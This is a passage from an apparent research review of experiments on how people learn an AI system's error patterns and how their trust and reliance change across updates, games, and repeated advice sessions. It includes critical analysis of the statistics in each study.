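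To see how people cope with an update, the researchers ran CAJA for 150 trials and raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% at trial 75. For one group of workers, the error boundary stayed the same. For another, it shrank, for example from all blue squares to small blue squares, so Marvin made no new kinds of error. For a third, Marvin mislabelled objects it had previously labelled correctly.

The compatible update improved the team's score. After the incompatible update, the score fell below what the researchers expected with no update, even though Marvin had become more accurate. Workers had to relearn the error boundary, and their performance then levelled off again. Bansal and colleagues plot this recovery but do not say how many trials it took, only that it happened within the remaining 75. At 85% accuracy, Marvin makes only about 11 errors in 75 trials, so the workers relearned from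 few examples.

For the comparison with no update, the researchers used scores from their earlier experiments and assumed that workers had finished learning by trial 75, rather than running a group without an update for all 150 trials. If workers would have kept improving, the incompatible update did more harm than the comparison suggests.

The payoffs and the length of the game also affect the result. A perfect player earns 3.2 cents per trial when Marvin is 80% accurate and 3.4 cents when it is 85% accurate, so the update can add at most 15 cents over the last 75 trials. Accepting one wrong label costs 16 cents, so a single extra mistake during relearning cancels that gain and takes 80 trials to earn back. Someone who used the new version for thousands of trials could still earn more overall, as long as they relearned the boundary and the AI did not change again first. People who use a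 commercial AI for months may go through several such changes.

Ordinary training does little to prevent new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained programs to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version was always better overall, but the compatibility scores were only between 0.40 and 0.76. The lowest score was for a program that predicted deaths, whose second version got wrong about 60% of the cases that the first had got right. This was a large increase in training data, and smaller updates might introduce fewer new errors.

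Developers can reduce the problem by changing what they train for. Training normally minimizes a loss L, which grows as the program gives less probability to the right answer. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for new errors:

Lc = L + λ · D

Here D is the same loss counted only for cases that the old version got right, and λ sets its weight. With λ = 1, the loss on such a case counts double. In their tests, developers could make an update somewhat more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but further gains in compatibility reduced accuracy more. These tests measured only the programs, so they do not show how much relearning the penalty would save a user.

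### Learning error patterns in less artificial tasks

CAJA players only have to look for Marvin's mistakes, but in most real tasks people also have to think about the task itself. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues studied 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game that helps Alzheimer's research. Players watch videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and judge whether the blood is flowing or stalled.

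The players first judged 20 practice videos with feedback and 40 videos without help. They then judged 40 videos with an AI's recommendations and were told the right answer after each one. Finally, they judged 40 more with the AI but without feedback. Half of the videos in each stage showed a stall. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time, so it made ten errors in every 40 videos. Some players got an AI that mostly missed stalls, others got one that mostly raised false alarms, and others got one that made both errors equally often.

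After the last stage, 72% of players disagreed or were unsure when asked if they understood how the AI made its decisions, and the same share did when asked if they knew what types of errors it made. Most players (62%) thought the AI was wrong equally often about stalled and flowing vessels, whichever version they had used.

| AI's errors in each set of 40 videos | Players who thought it made more errors on stalled vessels | Players who thought the errors were equal | Players who thought it made more errors on flowing vessels |
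|---|---|---|---|
| 5 missed stalls, 5 false alarms | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| 9 missed stalls, 1 false alarm | 4 | 11 | 2 |
| 1 missed stall, 9 false alarms | 1 | 10 | 5 |

Only nine of the 33 players who answered this question after using one of the two lopsided versions identified the more common error. They had seen enough evidence to identify it, because if an AI is equally likely to make either error, ten errors will split nine to one or more unevenly only about 2% of the time. The CAJA worker had seen about as many errors by trial 45, when she had nearly worked out the rule, but she was paid to find it and the objects had only three properties. The Stall Catchers players had a difficult visual task and no particular reason to keep count of the AI's errors.

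The AI still helped the players, raising their accuracy from 66% alone to 73% with its recommendations in the last stage. They followed about a third of the wrong recommendations from the version that raised false alarms and about half of those from the version that missed stalls. Inkpen and colleagues attribute this difference to the players' own abilities. Working alone, players correctly identified 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalled ones, so they were better able to catch a false alarm than a missed stall. People can therefore reject some of an AI's errors without knowing its error boundary, if they can check the answers themselves. CAJA prevents such checking by making the labels random.

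On a scale from 1 to 5, the players rated the AI's performance 2.45 after the stage with feedback and 3.32 after the later stage without it, although the AI was equally accurate in both. They may have rated it higher the second time because they no longer saw its mistakes. But all players went through the stages in the same order, so they could also have rated it higher because they had gotten used to the AI.

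The trivia experiment by Kelly and colleagues measured beliefs about an AI's strengths and weaknesses more directly. It used 16 sets of questions, four each on art history, video games, cities and maths. The AI players were early language models, far weaker than current ones. This matters little for comparing beliefs about AI with beliefs about people, because the researchers matched each AI player to human players of similar accuracy on every topic.

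Workers who received no feedback estimated that the AI would answer 3.0 more questions out of 12 than they had, and that another person would answer only 0.8 more. Among workers who received feedback, overall estimates began to change more slowly after four to six sets. At that point, each worker had seen each topic only once or twice, and their beliefs about individual topics were still developing.

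The less accurate AI player correctly answered 29% of questions on art, 31% on cities, 52% on video games and 63% on maths. After the first set on each topic, workers lowered their estimates for all four topics by a similar amount. This was a mistake for video games and maths, where their first estimates were already too low. Even by the fourth set on each topic, their estimates had not clearly settled. So although their overall estimate had levelled off, workers had not finished learning where the AI was strong and weak.

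Kelly and colleagues also fitted statistical models to the estimates. A model in which workers believed the AI had a separate ability for each topic predicted their later estimates better than one in which they believed it had a single general ability. But workers still expected a player who was good at one topic to be good at others. They expected this more strongly of AI players than of human players, by a wide margin, even though real performance was about equally correlated across topics for both.

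An error on one topic may lower a person's trust in an AI on topics where it does well. It may even lower their trust in other AI systems. In four experiments, *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) found that people generalize more broadly from an AI's error than from a comparable human error, apparently because they believed AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes.

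## Repeated rounds in cooperative games

Cooperative games require players to coordinate with the AI, which the assembly-line game did not. Researchers usually record the team's score and sometimes ask players what they believe about the AI, but scores and beliefs do not always change together.

### Guessing what an AI means

In the word game Passcode, one player knows a secret word and gives one-word hints until the other guesses it. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2020) had people play it with WordBot, a neural network that had learned from human word associations and could draw on a database of common knowledge.

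WordBot's behaviour was hard to predict from its design. Its database linked Paris to France, the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, but its hints for "Paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant". Gero and colleagues therefore studied its games to find out how it behaved, which gave them a standard for judging players' beliefs about it.

In their first study, 11 people recruited at IBM played ten games each, alone or in pairs, while thinking aloud. The researchers sorted 100 of the players' remarks into ten themes. The most common theme, with 18 remarks, was surprise or distress at an unexpected move. Some players defended WordBot even when looking back at clearly useless hints. Others blamed it at once and were slow to see that they had missed a connection, such as a hint being the opposite of the secret word. Players often changed their beliefs when they learned the word. This outcome feedback is ambiguous,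 because a hint that still looks strange could be WordBot's mistake or the player's.

In the second study, 89 online workers guessed words from WordBot's hints, with up to five guesses per word. They played either five or ten rounds and then rated statements about how WordBot works. The researchers called the half who won more often "winners" and the other half "losers". Higher ratings in the table mean stronger agreement.

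| Statement about WordBot | Winners' average | Losers' average | p-value | What WordBot did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts its hints to your guesses | 3.9 | 4.6 | 0.02 | Rarely adjusted them |
| Remembers earlier rounds | 3.6 | 4.4 | 0.01 | Kept no memory of them |
| Gives many antonyms | 3.5 | 4.6 | 0.01 | Gave antonyms 11% of the time |
| Gives many synonyms | 5.0 | 5.1 | 0.62 | Gave synonyms 29% of the time |
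| Knows about pop culture | 3.7 | 4.3 | 0.16 | Had no training data on it |
| Knows about places | 4.2 | 4.8 | 0.09 | Gave bad hints 35% of the time |
| Knows about food | 4.4 | 4.8 | 0.26 | Gave bad hints 11% of the time |

Gero and colleagues concluded that winners understood WordBot better, mainly because losers overestimated it. People who had played ten rounds did not answer any question significantly differently from people who had played five, so the extra rounds did not make their beliefs more accurate.

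Neither conclusion is very secure. Losers agreed more strongly with all seven statements, including the ones that were roughly true, so they may just have been readier to agree. A strict correction for testing seven statements would also require p-values below about 0.007. The comparison by experience could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, if the workers split evenly between five and ten rounds. Even ten rounds contain at most 50 hints, of which five or six would be antonyms, and only a few words about food or places. Gero and colleagues suggest that players may have seen too little of WordBot to learn which topics it handled well.

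### Did understanding bring the wins?

If winners did understand WordBot better, that may have helped them win. Suppose the secret word is "winter". WordBot's first hint is "cold", Ruth guesses "ice", and the next hint is "summer". If she thinks WordBot responds to her guesses, she may take "summer" as a correction and start looking for something warm. If she knows it mostly ignores them, she can give both hints equal weight and has a better chance of finding the answer.

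The result for antonyms does not fit this explanation well. Expecting antonyms should help a player with a hint like "summer", but losers expected them more than winners did. They may have lost first and then decided that the hints they couldn't understand must have been antonyms.

That would mean the games shaped the beliefs. Winning might also teach a player more than losing does. Ruth has usually worked out how at least some of the hints relate to the word when she guesses it, but she may never find out what WordBot meant if she runs out of guesses. However, losing gives players more evidence about whether WordBot adjusts its hints, because they see four hints that each follow a wrong guess, while a player who wins on the first hint sees none. WordBot rarely adjusts its hints, yet players who lost were more likely to believe that it does. Also, if wins taught people about WordBot, those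 who played ten rounds should have known more than those who played five, since they presumably won about twice as often. The survey showed no such difference, though it could have missed a small one.

Winning might also affect how people feel about their partner. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), winners of a game with an AI partner gave consistently higher ratings than losers, although only the difference in team cohesion was statistically significant. Feeling good about winning probably doesn't explain the Passcode result, because winners there credited WordBot with less ability than losers did.

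A single survey at the end cannot show whether understanding or winning came first. To find out, researchers could ask about players' beliefs before and during the games, or give some players easier words so that they win more often for reasons unrelated to understanding. Gero and colleagues instead balanced their word lists for difficulty, which made sense for their own comparisons.

Players can also learn about a partner without relying on wins. In the role-switching game, some people tested the AI by choosing particular roles on moves where the right answer was obvious, so they could judge its response whether or not they went on to win. A Passcode guesser cannot run this test because she doesn't know the word.

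### Why some beliefs shift and others stay fixed

In the drawing game iNNk, two people play against a neural network. One draws a secret word, and the other tries to guess it within 30 seconds and before the network does. The network is an opponent, but the players have to learn its error boundary because they win by making drawings that a person can recognize and the network cannot. In *I Want To See How Smart This AI Really Is*, Villareale, Harteveld and Zhu (2022) recorded ten pairs of students who knew little about AI. Each pair played three matches of at least six rounds, and the players explained their thinking during and after each match.

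Six pairs started from things they already knew about, such as databases or pattern recognition, and four worked mainly from what happened in the game. When they had a new idea, six pairs built it on earlier ideas, while the other four mostly dropped what they had thought before.

One of the pairs that built on earlier ideas first assumed that the network compares each drawing with a bank of images. After a loss, they decided that it was good at obvious drawings. They then found that extra drawings confused it, and later that it seemed to focus on the largest part of the picture, so they drew bigger distractions. Another pair moved from one idea to the next. They thought first that the network recognized basic shapes, then that it looked at the centre of the canvas, and then that it could predict what they would draw. They discovered that drawing upside down beat it, but after losing once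 with this trick, they suspected that it had learned their strategy.

One loss was weak evidence that the network had learned, since a network that usually fails on upside-down drawings will still get some right. The first pair concluded that the network does not learn over time, so at least one pair was wrong. Villareale and colleagues suggest that some players thought the network was learning because the game presented it as another player.

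Players tended to change their beliefs after losing a round, but some did not. One player still said after the last match that the network takes images and learns from them. This player's teammate saw the same rounds but changed their mind in the final match, after considering the confidence percentages on the screen. The first player's explanation was so general that it fitted wins and losses equally well, so no round gave a clear reason to give it up. The teammate had noticed the percentages, which called for a more specific explanation.

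These players probably changed their ideas more often than people normally would, because the researchers asked them to stop using any strategy they thought was working. The study also did not compare the accuracy of their beliefs. One pair produced eleven ideas and another four, but these counts don't measure accuracy, since Villareale and colleagues note that more ideas did not mean a better understanding.

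Several days of play may not produce a shift either. In *A Cognitive Approach to Game Usability and Design* (Graham, Zheng and Gonzalez, 2006), five beginners played the strategy game Command & Conquer Generals for two hours a day over five days. After a day of training, they played the same 12-minute mission roughly 30 times. Simple AI programs controlled the detailed behaviour of units such as snipers, tanks and helicopters.

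To find out how players thought about these units, the researchers asked them to rate how similar each pair was. They then used a statistical method called multidimensional scaling to turn the ratings into a map that placed similar units close together. An expert judged whether the map reflected what the units looked like (such as foot soldiers or vehicles) or what they did (such as being good against tanks).

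All five players began with maps that grouped the units by appearance. By the end, one player's map clearly grouped them by function, two still grouped them by appearance, and the expert could not classify the other two. With five players and one expert, this is only a pilot study. It is also one of the few game studies that lasted several days, but Graham and colleagues collected ratings every hour and report only the first and last results, which do not show when beliefs shifted or whether players forgot anything overnight.

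### Wrong beliefs about a StarCraft partner

Experience with other AI systems can make a new one harder to understand. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, recruited people who had played the strategy game StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours. The players defended a base with two groups of soldiers and could hand one group to an AI. The researchers designed the AI to fail in about a third of the attacks. For example, if an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the number of soldiers was odd, the AI stopped shooting and walked its soldiers towards the enemy.

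This rule has only two conditions, like many in the assembly-line game. But a StarCraft player has a whole battle to watch and no reason to check whether the number of soldiers is odd. Players were also used to commercial games, where the AI usually does what they expect.

Some players decided after a few failures that the AI was terrible and were reluctant to use it, although it was built to do well in about two-thirds of the attacks. Others explained its behavior in human terms, saying it was overwhelmed or scared of big enemies. When it simply attacked the nearest enemy, they sometimes credited it with elaborate tactics. A few even rejected a correct explanation they had understood, because a person would never fail in that way.

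Druce and colleagues call these beliefs "impressively wrong" and surprisingly persistent, but they do not report how many players held them or for how long. They found no evidence that players' understanding or performance improved significantly with repeated play alone, but both improved after players received explanations of the AI's decisions.

Players became better at choosing when to use the AI and found ways around its faults. Some used their own soldiers to draw enemies out of the bottom left quarter so that the AI would keep fighting. Players who did not know the rule would have had little reason to do this, so understanding it probably improved their results. This supports the view that understanding an AI can help players win, although it does not show that it did so in Passcode. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because players had already played with the AI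 before they received the explanations.

### A flat score while the division of labour changed

In Overcooked, a cooking game much like the one Ruth plays, two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it on a plate and deliver it. McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) used the game in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* to demonstrate software for running online experiments. Each participant played 20 episodes with the same partner in a session of about 15 minutes. After excluding people who were inactive or left the page, the researchers had 23 people who had played with an AI and 18 pairs of people who had played together. The AI had learned the game by playing with a copy of itself, and it did not change during the experiment.

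The human pairs delivered more and more dishes. The scores of the human-AI teams did not change significantly over the 20 episodes, but the people in them delivered a growing share of the dishes themselves and left more of the onion work to the AI.

McDonald and Gonzalez think people were probably still learning, but the score didn't show it because the AI could do most of the job alone. Suppose Ruth and the AI deliver six dishes in their first episode, five by the AI and one by Ruth. By the twentieth episode, she has learned that the AI always refills the pot, so she waits nearby with a plate. Now they deliver three dishes each. Their score is still six, because her two extra deliveries replaced two that the AI would have made. Two human beginners have no expert partner to make up for their mistakes, so if each goes from one delivery to two, their score doubles.

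This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Two copies of the AI delivered about 7.5 dishes per episode, substantially more than the human-AI teams, so the teams had room to improve. If people did learn about the AI, this did not remove whatever was slowing the team down. One possible cause is that the AI had trained only with a copy of itself, so it may have coordinated badly with a person who played differently, however well that person understood it.

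The growing share of deliveries also has other possible explanations. People may have learned the controls and the kitchen layout without learning anything about their partner, or they may have preferred to deliver because that is when the score goes up. The comparison with human pairs has a similar problem, because a human pair contains two beginners who both improve, while a human-AI team contains only one. The researchers also recruited the two groups separately, so the groups may have differed from the start.

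McDonald and Gonzalez do not report the AI's score with a partner who stands still, which would show how much each person added. They describe their studies as "proof-of-concept demonstrations" of the software and did not set out to settle such questions.

*Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) paired trained AI agents with people in Overcooked and measured how much each player relied on the other's actions to reach the shared goal. Teams with higher scores did not necessarily rely on each other more.

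McDonald and Gonzalez also tested a volleyball game in which two players try to keep the ball off their own side of the court. They used rally length as a rough measure of skill. Rallies between a person and an AI lasted longer than rallies between two people because the AI reliably returned the ball. Rally length alone could therefore make the people who played with the AI seem better at volleyball than those who played with another person. Neither group improved much over 30 points.

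### Four rounds with a teammate people could inspect

When an AI can react far faster than a person, the team's score can depend mostly on the AI's speed. To avoid this, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, changed Overcooked so that both players moved at the same time. They used two kitchens that rewarded cooperation. In the first, a barrier separated the players, so neither could finish a dish without the other. In the second, they could work separately, but a dish that mixed onions and tomatoes earned 50 points instead of 30 and was easiest to make by passing ingredients across a counter.

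Fifty people took part, ten with each of five types of AI teammate, and each person played four rounds in each kitchen. Four of the teammates started with a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions about the kitchen that leads to an action. Each tree had only two or three possible endings. The fifth teammate was a neural network that had trained with many different partners.

| AI teammate | Could people see its rules? | Could its rules change between rounds? | Improvement in the kitchen with a barrier | Improvement in the open kitchen |
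|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree that the player could edit | Yes | Yes | Not significant | Significant |
| Decision tree that retrained itself on the player's games | Yes | Yes | Not significant | Significant |
| Fixed decision tree, visible | Yes | No | Not significant | Not significant |
| Fixed decision tree, hidden | No | No | Not significant | Not significant |
| Fixed neural network | No | No | Not significant | Not significant |

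Teams that could see the AI's fixed tree did not improve significantly and did no better than teams with the hidden one. Scores rose only when the AI itself could change, which makes the improvement hard to interpret as human learning. The retraining teammate spent five minutes after each round adapting to the person's play and kept the new rules only if they did better in simulated games, so its team could improve even if the person learned nothing.

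The editable teammate provides better evidence of understanding, because a player who wants to fix a problem deliberately has to work out which rule causes it, although she could also just try a change and see whether it helps. People who were more familiar with decision trees improved more in the open kitchen, so some of the gain may reflect experience with such diagrams.

In the kitchen with a barrier, the AI could not do most of the work alone, so the flat scores there need a different explanation from those of McDonald and Gonzalez. Four rounds may have been too few. The groups were also very small. Paleja and colleagues compared the first round with the last and required a p-value below 0.01 to allow for five comparisons. With ten people, a standard two-sided version of their test can reach this threshold only if at least eight improve, so a modest improvement would easily have gone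 undetected.

Teams with the editable AI in this kitchen seemed to get worse after the first round and then recover. Paleja and colleagues relate this to Tuckman's model, in which new teams go through a period of conflict before they settle on a way of working and perform well. They suggest that these teams were just starting to settle when the experiment ended, and recommend studies with more rounds. The pattern comes from ten people, so it may also be due to chance.

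Some of the best results came from teams that showed no significant improvement. In the kitchen with a barrier, people with the neural network reached significantly higher best scores than people with any other teammate. In the open kitchen, their best scores were higher than those of every group except people with the editable tree. The network was the stronger player from the start. With simulated partners, it averaged 403 points against the decision tree's 315 in the kitchen with a barrier, and 295 against 171 in the open kitchen.

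A strong AI can also limit what a team achieves. Paleja and colleagues programmed two pairs of agents for the open kitchen. The pair that worked separately scored 306, and the pair that shared ingredients scored 408. None of the human-AI teams came near 408, and people who played with the neural network could not score far above 306. A plateau near 306 could mean that the AI cooperates poorly rather than that the person has stopped learning.

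In the researchers' example from a third kitchen, a person played with an AI from earlier research. When the person put ingredients on a counter for the AI to collect, the AI stood still for about 80% of the rest of the game, and the team scored nothing. When the person adapted to the AI's habit of working separately, the team scored 40. The person had correctly learned what the AI would do, but the AI's way of playing was still worse than the one the person would have preferred.

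### What a game score can show

A team's score depends on the AI's skill, the person's skill at the game, and how well the two coordinate. Knowing the AI mainly affects coordination. A rising score is therefore good evidence that the person understands the AI better only if the AI stays the same and researchers can separate the person's knowledge of the AI from their skill at the game.

Researchers could separate learning the partner from learning the game by switching partners. Suppose Ruth plays 20 episodes with one AI and then switches to another that is equally good with new players but has different habits. If her team's score drops from eight dishes to six, about two of the eight probably came from knowing her first partner. If the score stays at eight, she has mostly learned the game. None of these studies included such a test or a more direct measure of what players understood.

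| Study | Evidence about what players believed | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Gero and colleagues | Survey after the last round | Beliefs before and during play, and predictions of WordBot's next hint |
| Villareale and colleagues | Players' own explanations | A score for how accurate the explanations were |
| Graham and colleagues | Ratings of how similar units were | Predictions of what the units would do |
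| Druce and colleagues | Assessments before and after explanations | Counts of wrong beliefs, and how long each one lasted |
| McDonald and Gonzalez | Questionnaire after the last episode | Predictions of the AI's next move at several points during play |
| Paleja and colleagues | Ratings of workload, teamwork and the AI | A test of whether players knew what the AI's rules would make it do |

Asking players to predict the AI's next move would come closest to the accuracy measures used with AI advisers, but people can predict well for the wrong reasons. Popowski (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, found that people who had correctly worked out an algorithm's aim predicted its behaviour with 97.5% accuracy. Many others predicted it well with an idea that was only partly right or even wrong. Such an idea may work for many rounds, until the player meets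 a situation where it leads to the wrong prediction.

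## Three sessions in a week with an AI adviser

Most of the game studies ended after one session, so they cannot show what people still know about an AI when they return days later. In *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) followed 201 online workers who used the same AI adviser in three sessions, two days apart.

In every session, participants did two searches on a mock housing website. Each search was for a tenant with specific requirements, such as a student who wanted a shared room for at most €300. Only one of the 12 houses on the site met all the requirements, and finding it earned a 25 pence bonus. Participants could click through the houses themselves or ask the adviser, which presented one house as a match.

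The adviser was either right in both searches of a session or wrong in both. This allowed eight possible sequences over three sessions, and between 24 and 26 people completed each. Tolmeijer and colleagues label the groups with three digits, 1 for an accurate session and 0 for an inaccurate one, so group 110 had two accurate sessions and then an inaccurate one. In the procedure they describe, participants received no outcome feedback. They could find out that a suggestion was wrong only by checking the house against the requirements or by noticing a missing bonus.

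### Opening advice and submitting it

The researchers measured reliance by counting how many participants opened the adviser's suggestion, and how many of those then submitted the suggested house as their answer. Opening a suggestion commits a participant to very little, since they can still check the house and reject it. Submitting the house shows stronger reliance, although some participants will have checked it first.

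Participants who opened a suggestion submitted it 62% of the time on average in accurate sessions and 15% of the time in inaccurate ones. How often they opened suggestions varied less. In seven of the eight groups, more than half of the participants opened the advice in an average search. The exception was the group whose adviser was wrong in all three sessions, where the share opening it fell from 54% in the first search to 29% in the last. People who stop opening advice would not notice if it improved.

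Participants could tell good suggestions from bad ones before they had any experience with the adviser. In the first search, 40% of those who opened a correct suggestion submitted it, compared with 8% of those who opened a wrong one. Participants in Jones and colleagues' study accepted AI advice far more readily at first, but the answer to a physics question is much harder to check than whether a house is over budget.

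### What a good first session left behind

A good first session made people more willing to accept the adviser's next suggestion, even when it was wrong. The table shows results from the first search after the two-day break. The counts are the shares in the paper multiplied by the group sizes.

| Experience before the search | Submitted the suggestion when it was right | Submitted the suggestion when it was wrong |
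|---|---|---|
| None (first search of the study) | 29 of 72 (40%) | 5 of 66 (8%) |
| One accurate session, two days earlier | 19 of 37 (51%) | 13 of 37 (35%) |
| One inaccurate session, two days earlier | 15 of 31 (48%) | 1 of 28 (4%) |

The adviser's past accuracy made almost no difference to how often people submitted a correct house. But people whose adviser had been right two days earlier submitted a wrong house far more often than people whose adviser had been wrong (35% against 4%), probably because they had begun to check less. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap, but Tolmeijer and colleagues did not set out to test this comparison, and the pattern did not return in the third session. After two accurate sessions, only 2 of the 19 people who opened a wrong suggestion in the next search submitted it.

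The effect on opening the advice was weaker. At the start of the second session, 74 of 101 people opened it after an accurate first session, and 59 of 100 did so after an inaccurate one. Some of this 14-point gap was there from the beginning. In their first search, before they could know how good the advice was, 71% of the first group and 66% of the second opened it.

Participants filled in a 12-item trust questionnaire at the end of each session, and the researchers compared the groups' averages over all three sessions. Among the groups with one accurate session, people who had it first reported significantly more trust than people who had it last. Those who had it last trusted the adviser no more than people whose adviser was always wrong. Among the groups with two accurate sessions, the order made no significant difference. Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that first impressions matter,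 mostly when the adviser is usually wrong.

However, average trust across sessions is higher when the adviser's successes come early, even if the first session has no special influence. Suppose Ruth's trust starts at 4 on a seven-point scale. After each session, it moves halfway towards 6 if the adviser was right, or halfway towards 2 if it was wrong.

- If only the first session is accurate, her ratings are 5, 3.5 and 2.75, with an average of 3.75.
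- If only the last session is accurate, her ratings are 3, 2.5 and 4.25, with an average of 3.25.

Ruth treats every session alike, yet her average trust is higher when the adviser succeeds early, because an early success affects more of her ratings than a late one does. By the end of the third session, however, she trusts the recently accurate adviser more. The result for average trust therefore shows that trust carries over from one session to the next, but not that a first impression counts for more than a later one.

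First impressions may also matter more to people who can recognize an error. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) compared novices with people who knew the subject, within a single session. The order of right and wrong answers affected trust only among the knowledgeable participants. Those who saw the errors first started with low trust, which then rose only slightly. House hunters resemble the knowledgeable group because they can see without special training that a suggested house doesn't fit.

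### Recovery and slow change

Trust recovered after a bad start. In the group with one inaccurate session followed by two accurate ones, trust rose significantly after the second session and again after the third. Tolmeijer and colleagues had expected no significant recovery. They suggest that participants may have thought the adviser was learning, which would make its early mistakes easier to excuse. In fact, the researchers had decided in advance when the adviser would show the right house and when it would show a wrong one, so it was not learning.

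Reliance could recover faster than trust. One group had two inaccurate sessions and then an accurate one. In the third session, 15 of the 24 participants in this group opened the first suggestion, and 10 of those 15 submitted it. They could do this without having regained their trust in the adviser, because they could check the house. The nine who did not open the suggestion may have trusted the adviser least, so the 10 out of 15 may overstate how far the whole group had recovered.

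Trust fell significantly when an inaccurate session followed an accurate one. When two sessions in a row were both accurate or both inaccurate, trust usually kept moving in the same direction, but most of these changes were not statistically significant. Tolmeijer and colleagues say that studies with more sessions are needed to find out whether trust levels off. Their participants made only six decisions over five days, fewer than Li and Steyvers' participants made in about the first two minutes. So few decisions can show carry-over between sessions, but not whether trust eventually levels off.

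### How much reliance survived the break?

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of retention. Groups 110 and 111 received identical treatment through the second session, with correct advice in all four searches, so their 51 members can reasonably be pooled.

| Search | Opened the suggestion | Submitted it | Share of those who opened it | Share of all 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1, first search | 37 | 14 | 38% | 27% |
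| Session 1, second search | 34 | 22 | 65% | 43% |
| Session 2, first search | 37 | 19 | 51% | 37% |
| Session 2, second search | 41 | 28 | 68% | 55% |

Among people who opened the advice, submission rose by 27 percentage points during the first session and then fell by 13 points over the two-day break. Their retention score was (51 − 38)/(65 − 38), meaning they kept about half of what they had gained. They made up the loss by the second search of the new session. There are several reasons to doubt that this was forgetting followed by quick relearning, although it looks like it.

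With only about 35 people at each point, each share has a standard error of roughly 8 percentage points, and the difference between two shares has a standard error of about 12. The true change over the break could be anything from a loss of 36 points to a gain of 9. This calculation is approximate because it treats the two points as separate samples, although many of the same people were in both.

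People also chose whether to open the advice, and three fewer opened it in the second search than in the first. If sceptics stopped opening it, the submission rate among those who still did would rise without anyone changing their mind. The rate would fall again if the sceptics gave the adviser another try two days later. Counting all 51 people avoids this problem. On that count, submissions fell from 22 to 19 over the break, and retention was 5/8, or 63%.

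Almost all of the loss came from one of the two groups. Over the break, the submission rate among those who opened the advice went from 63% to 61% in group 111 and from 67% to 42% in group 110, although the two groups had experienced the same thing until then. Over group 111's second break, the rate rose from 65% to 84%. Group 011 also had two accurate sessions in a row. Across all four breaks between accurate sessions, the pooled rate went from 65% (45 of 69) before the break to 60% (44 of 73) after it.

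Submission still tended to rise within a session. In all three sessions, it was higher in the second search than in the first for every group that received accurate advice. People may forget a little about the adviser between sessions, or they may look around the website by hand before they return to the adviser. Asking them at the start of each session how accurate they expect the adviser to be would help separate these explanations.

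### Errors in a sequence of legal cases

The housing study varied accuracy only from session to session, so it cannot show how people react to a single mistake by an otherwise good adviser. A series of experiments led by Patricia Kahr at Eindhoven University of Technology followed trust and reliance from one decision to the next. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), participants estimated jail terms for 20 criminal cases with advice from a simulated AI of either high or low accuracy. They trusted the accurate AI more. Their trust in it grew over the 20 cases, and reliance did not decline.

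Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice*, reported similar results along with a replication. Participants estimated the sentence in each case before and after they saw the advice, and they relied more on the accurate AI. Explanations that resembled human reasoning increased reliance only when the AI was accurate. People who reported more trust after one case also tended to rely on the AI more in later cases, and people who had relied on it more tended to report more trust afterwards. Experience could produce this pattern, but so could stable differences between people, since someone who is generally trusting will score high on both measures throughout.

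The timing of an error also mattered. *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) gave 208 people 14 legal cases, with an AI error either early or late in the sequence. Trust dropped significantly after errors at either point, then recovered quickly. Reliance dropped significantly only after early errors, then also recovered. The researchers suggest that people who have seen an AI perform well become more tolerant of an occasional mistake.

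Some of this tolerance is reasonable, because a mistake should lower a person's estimate of the AI less after she has seen it give many right answers. For example, a person might expect the AI to be right 70% of the time and give that belief the weight of ten observations. If the first answer she sees is wrong, her estimate should fall from 70% to 7/11, or 64%. If she sees ten right answers first, her estimate should rise to 17/20, or 85%, and a mistake should then lower it only to 17/21, or 81%. To show that people become too tolerant, researchers would have to compare people's actual estimates with ones calculated this way.

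Kahr later extended this work in her dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), with an experiment in which people planned deliveries with AI advice in four sessions over two weeks while the AI's performance changed. Across all her studies, she concludes that early experiences can anchor people's behaviour, so that they rely on the AI too much or too little for a while after its performance changes. People also became more tolerant of errors as they grew familiar with an AI, which she notes may not always be appropriate. Trust and reliance influenced each other but changed differently over time.

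*Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* reports interviews with logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, the longest experience in this line of research. According to de Jong, the experts had come to trust the system even though they recognized its imperfections. They apparently knew at least some of its weaknesses, but interviews about the past cannot show how long they took to learn them or whether they had missed others.

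### Five days with a chatbot that forgot everything

In the housing and sentencing studies, the researchers decided when the AI was right, so they could compare trust with accuracy. That comparison is harder with personal advice, which has no set of correct answers. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues asked 992 people to talk with a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. For one group, the chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations. For another, it received a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire they had filled in beforehand. The control group's chatbot had no personal information and kept nothing from one session to the next.

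Ratings of the chatbot's competence rose in all three groups by about 0.14 points per session, or 0.56 points from the first day to the fifth. Ratings of its usefulness rose at the same rate, and people reported feeling closer to it. None of these increases differed significantly between the groups. Participants also became more willing to follow its advice. Their ratings of how appropriate its responses were did not change.

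These results suggest that much of the rise in the chatbot's competence ratings came from people's growing familiarity with it, rather than from better advice. The control version had no memory of the person, so it could not have learned from earlier sessions how to advise her. The version with a memory could have, but its competence ratings rose no faster. If the responses had been getting better, one might also expect people to find them more appropriate.

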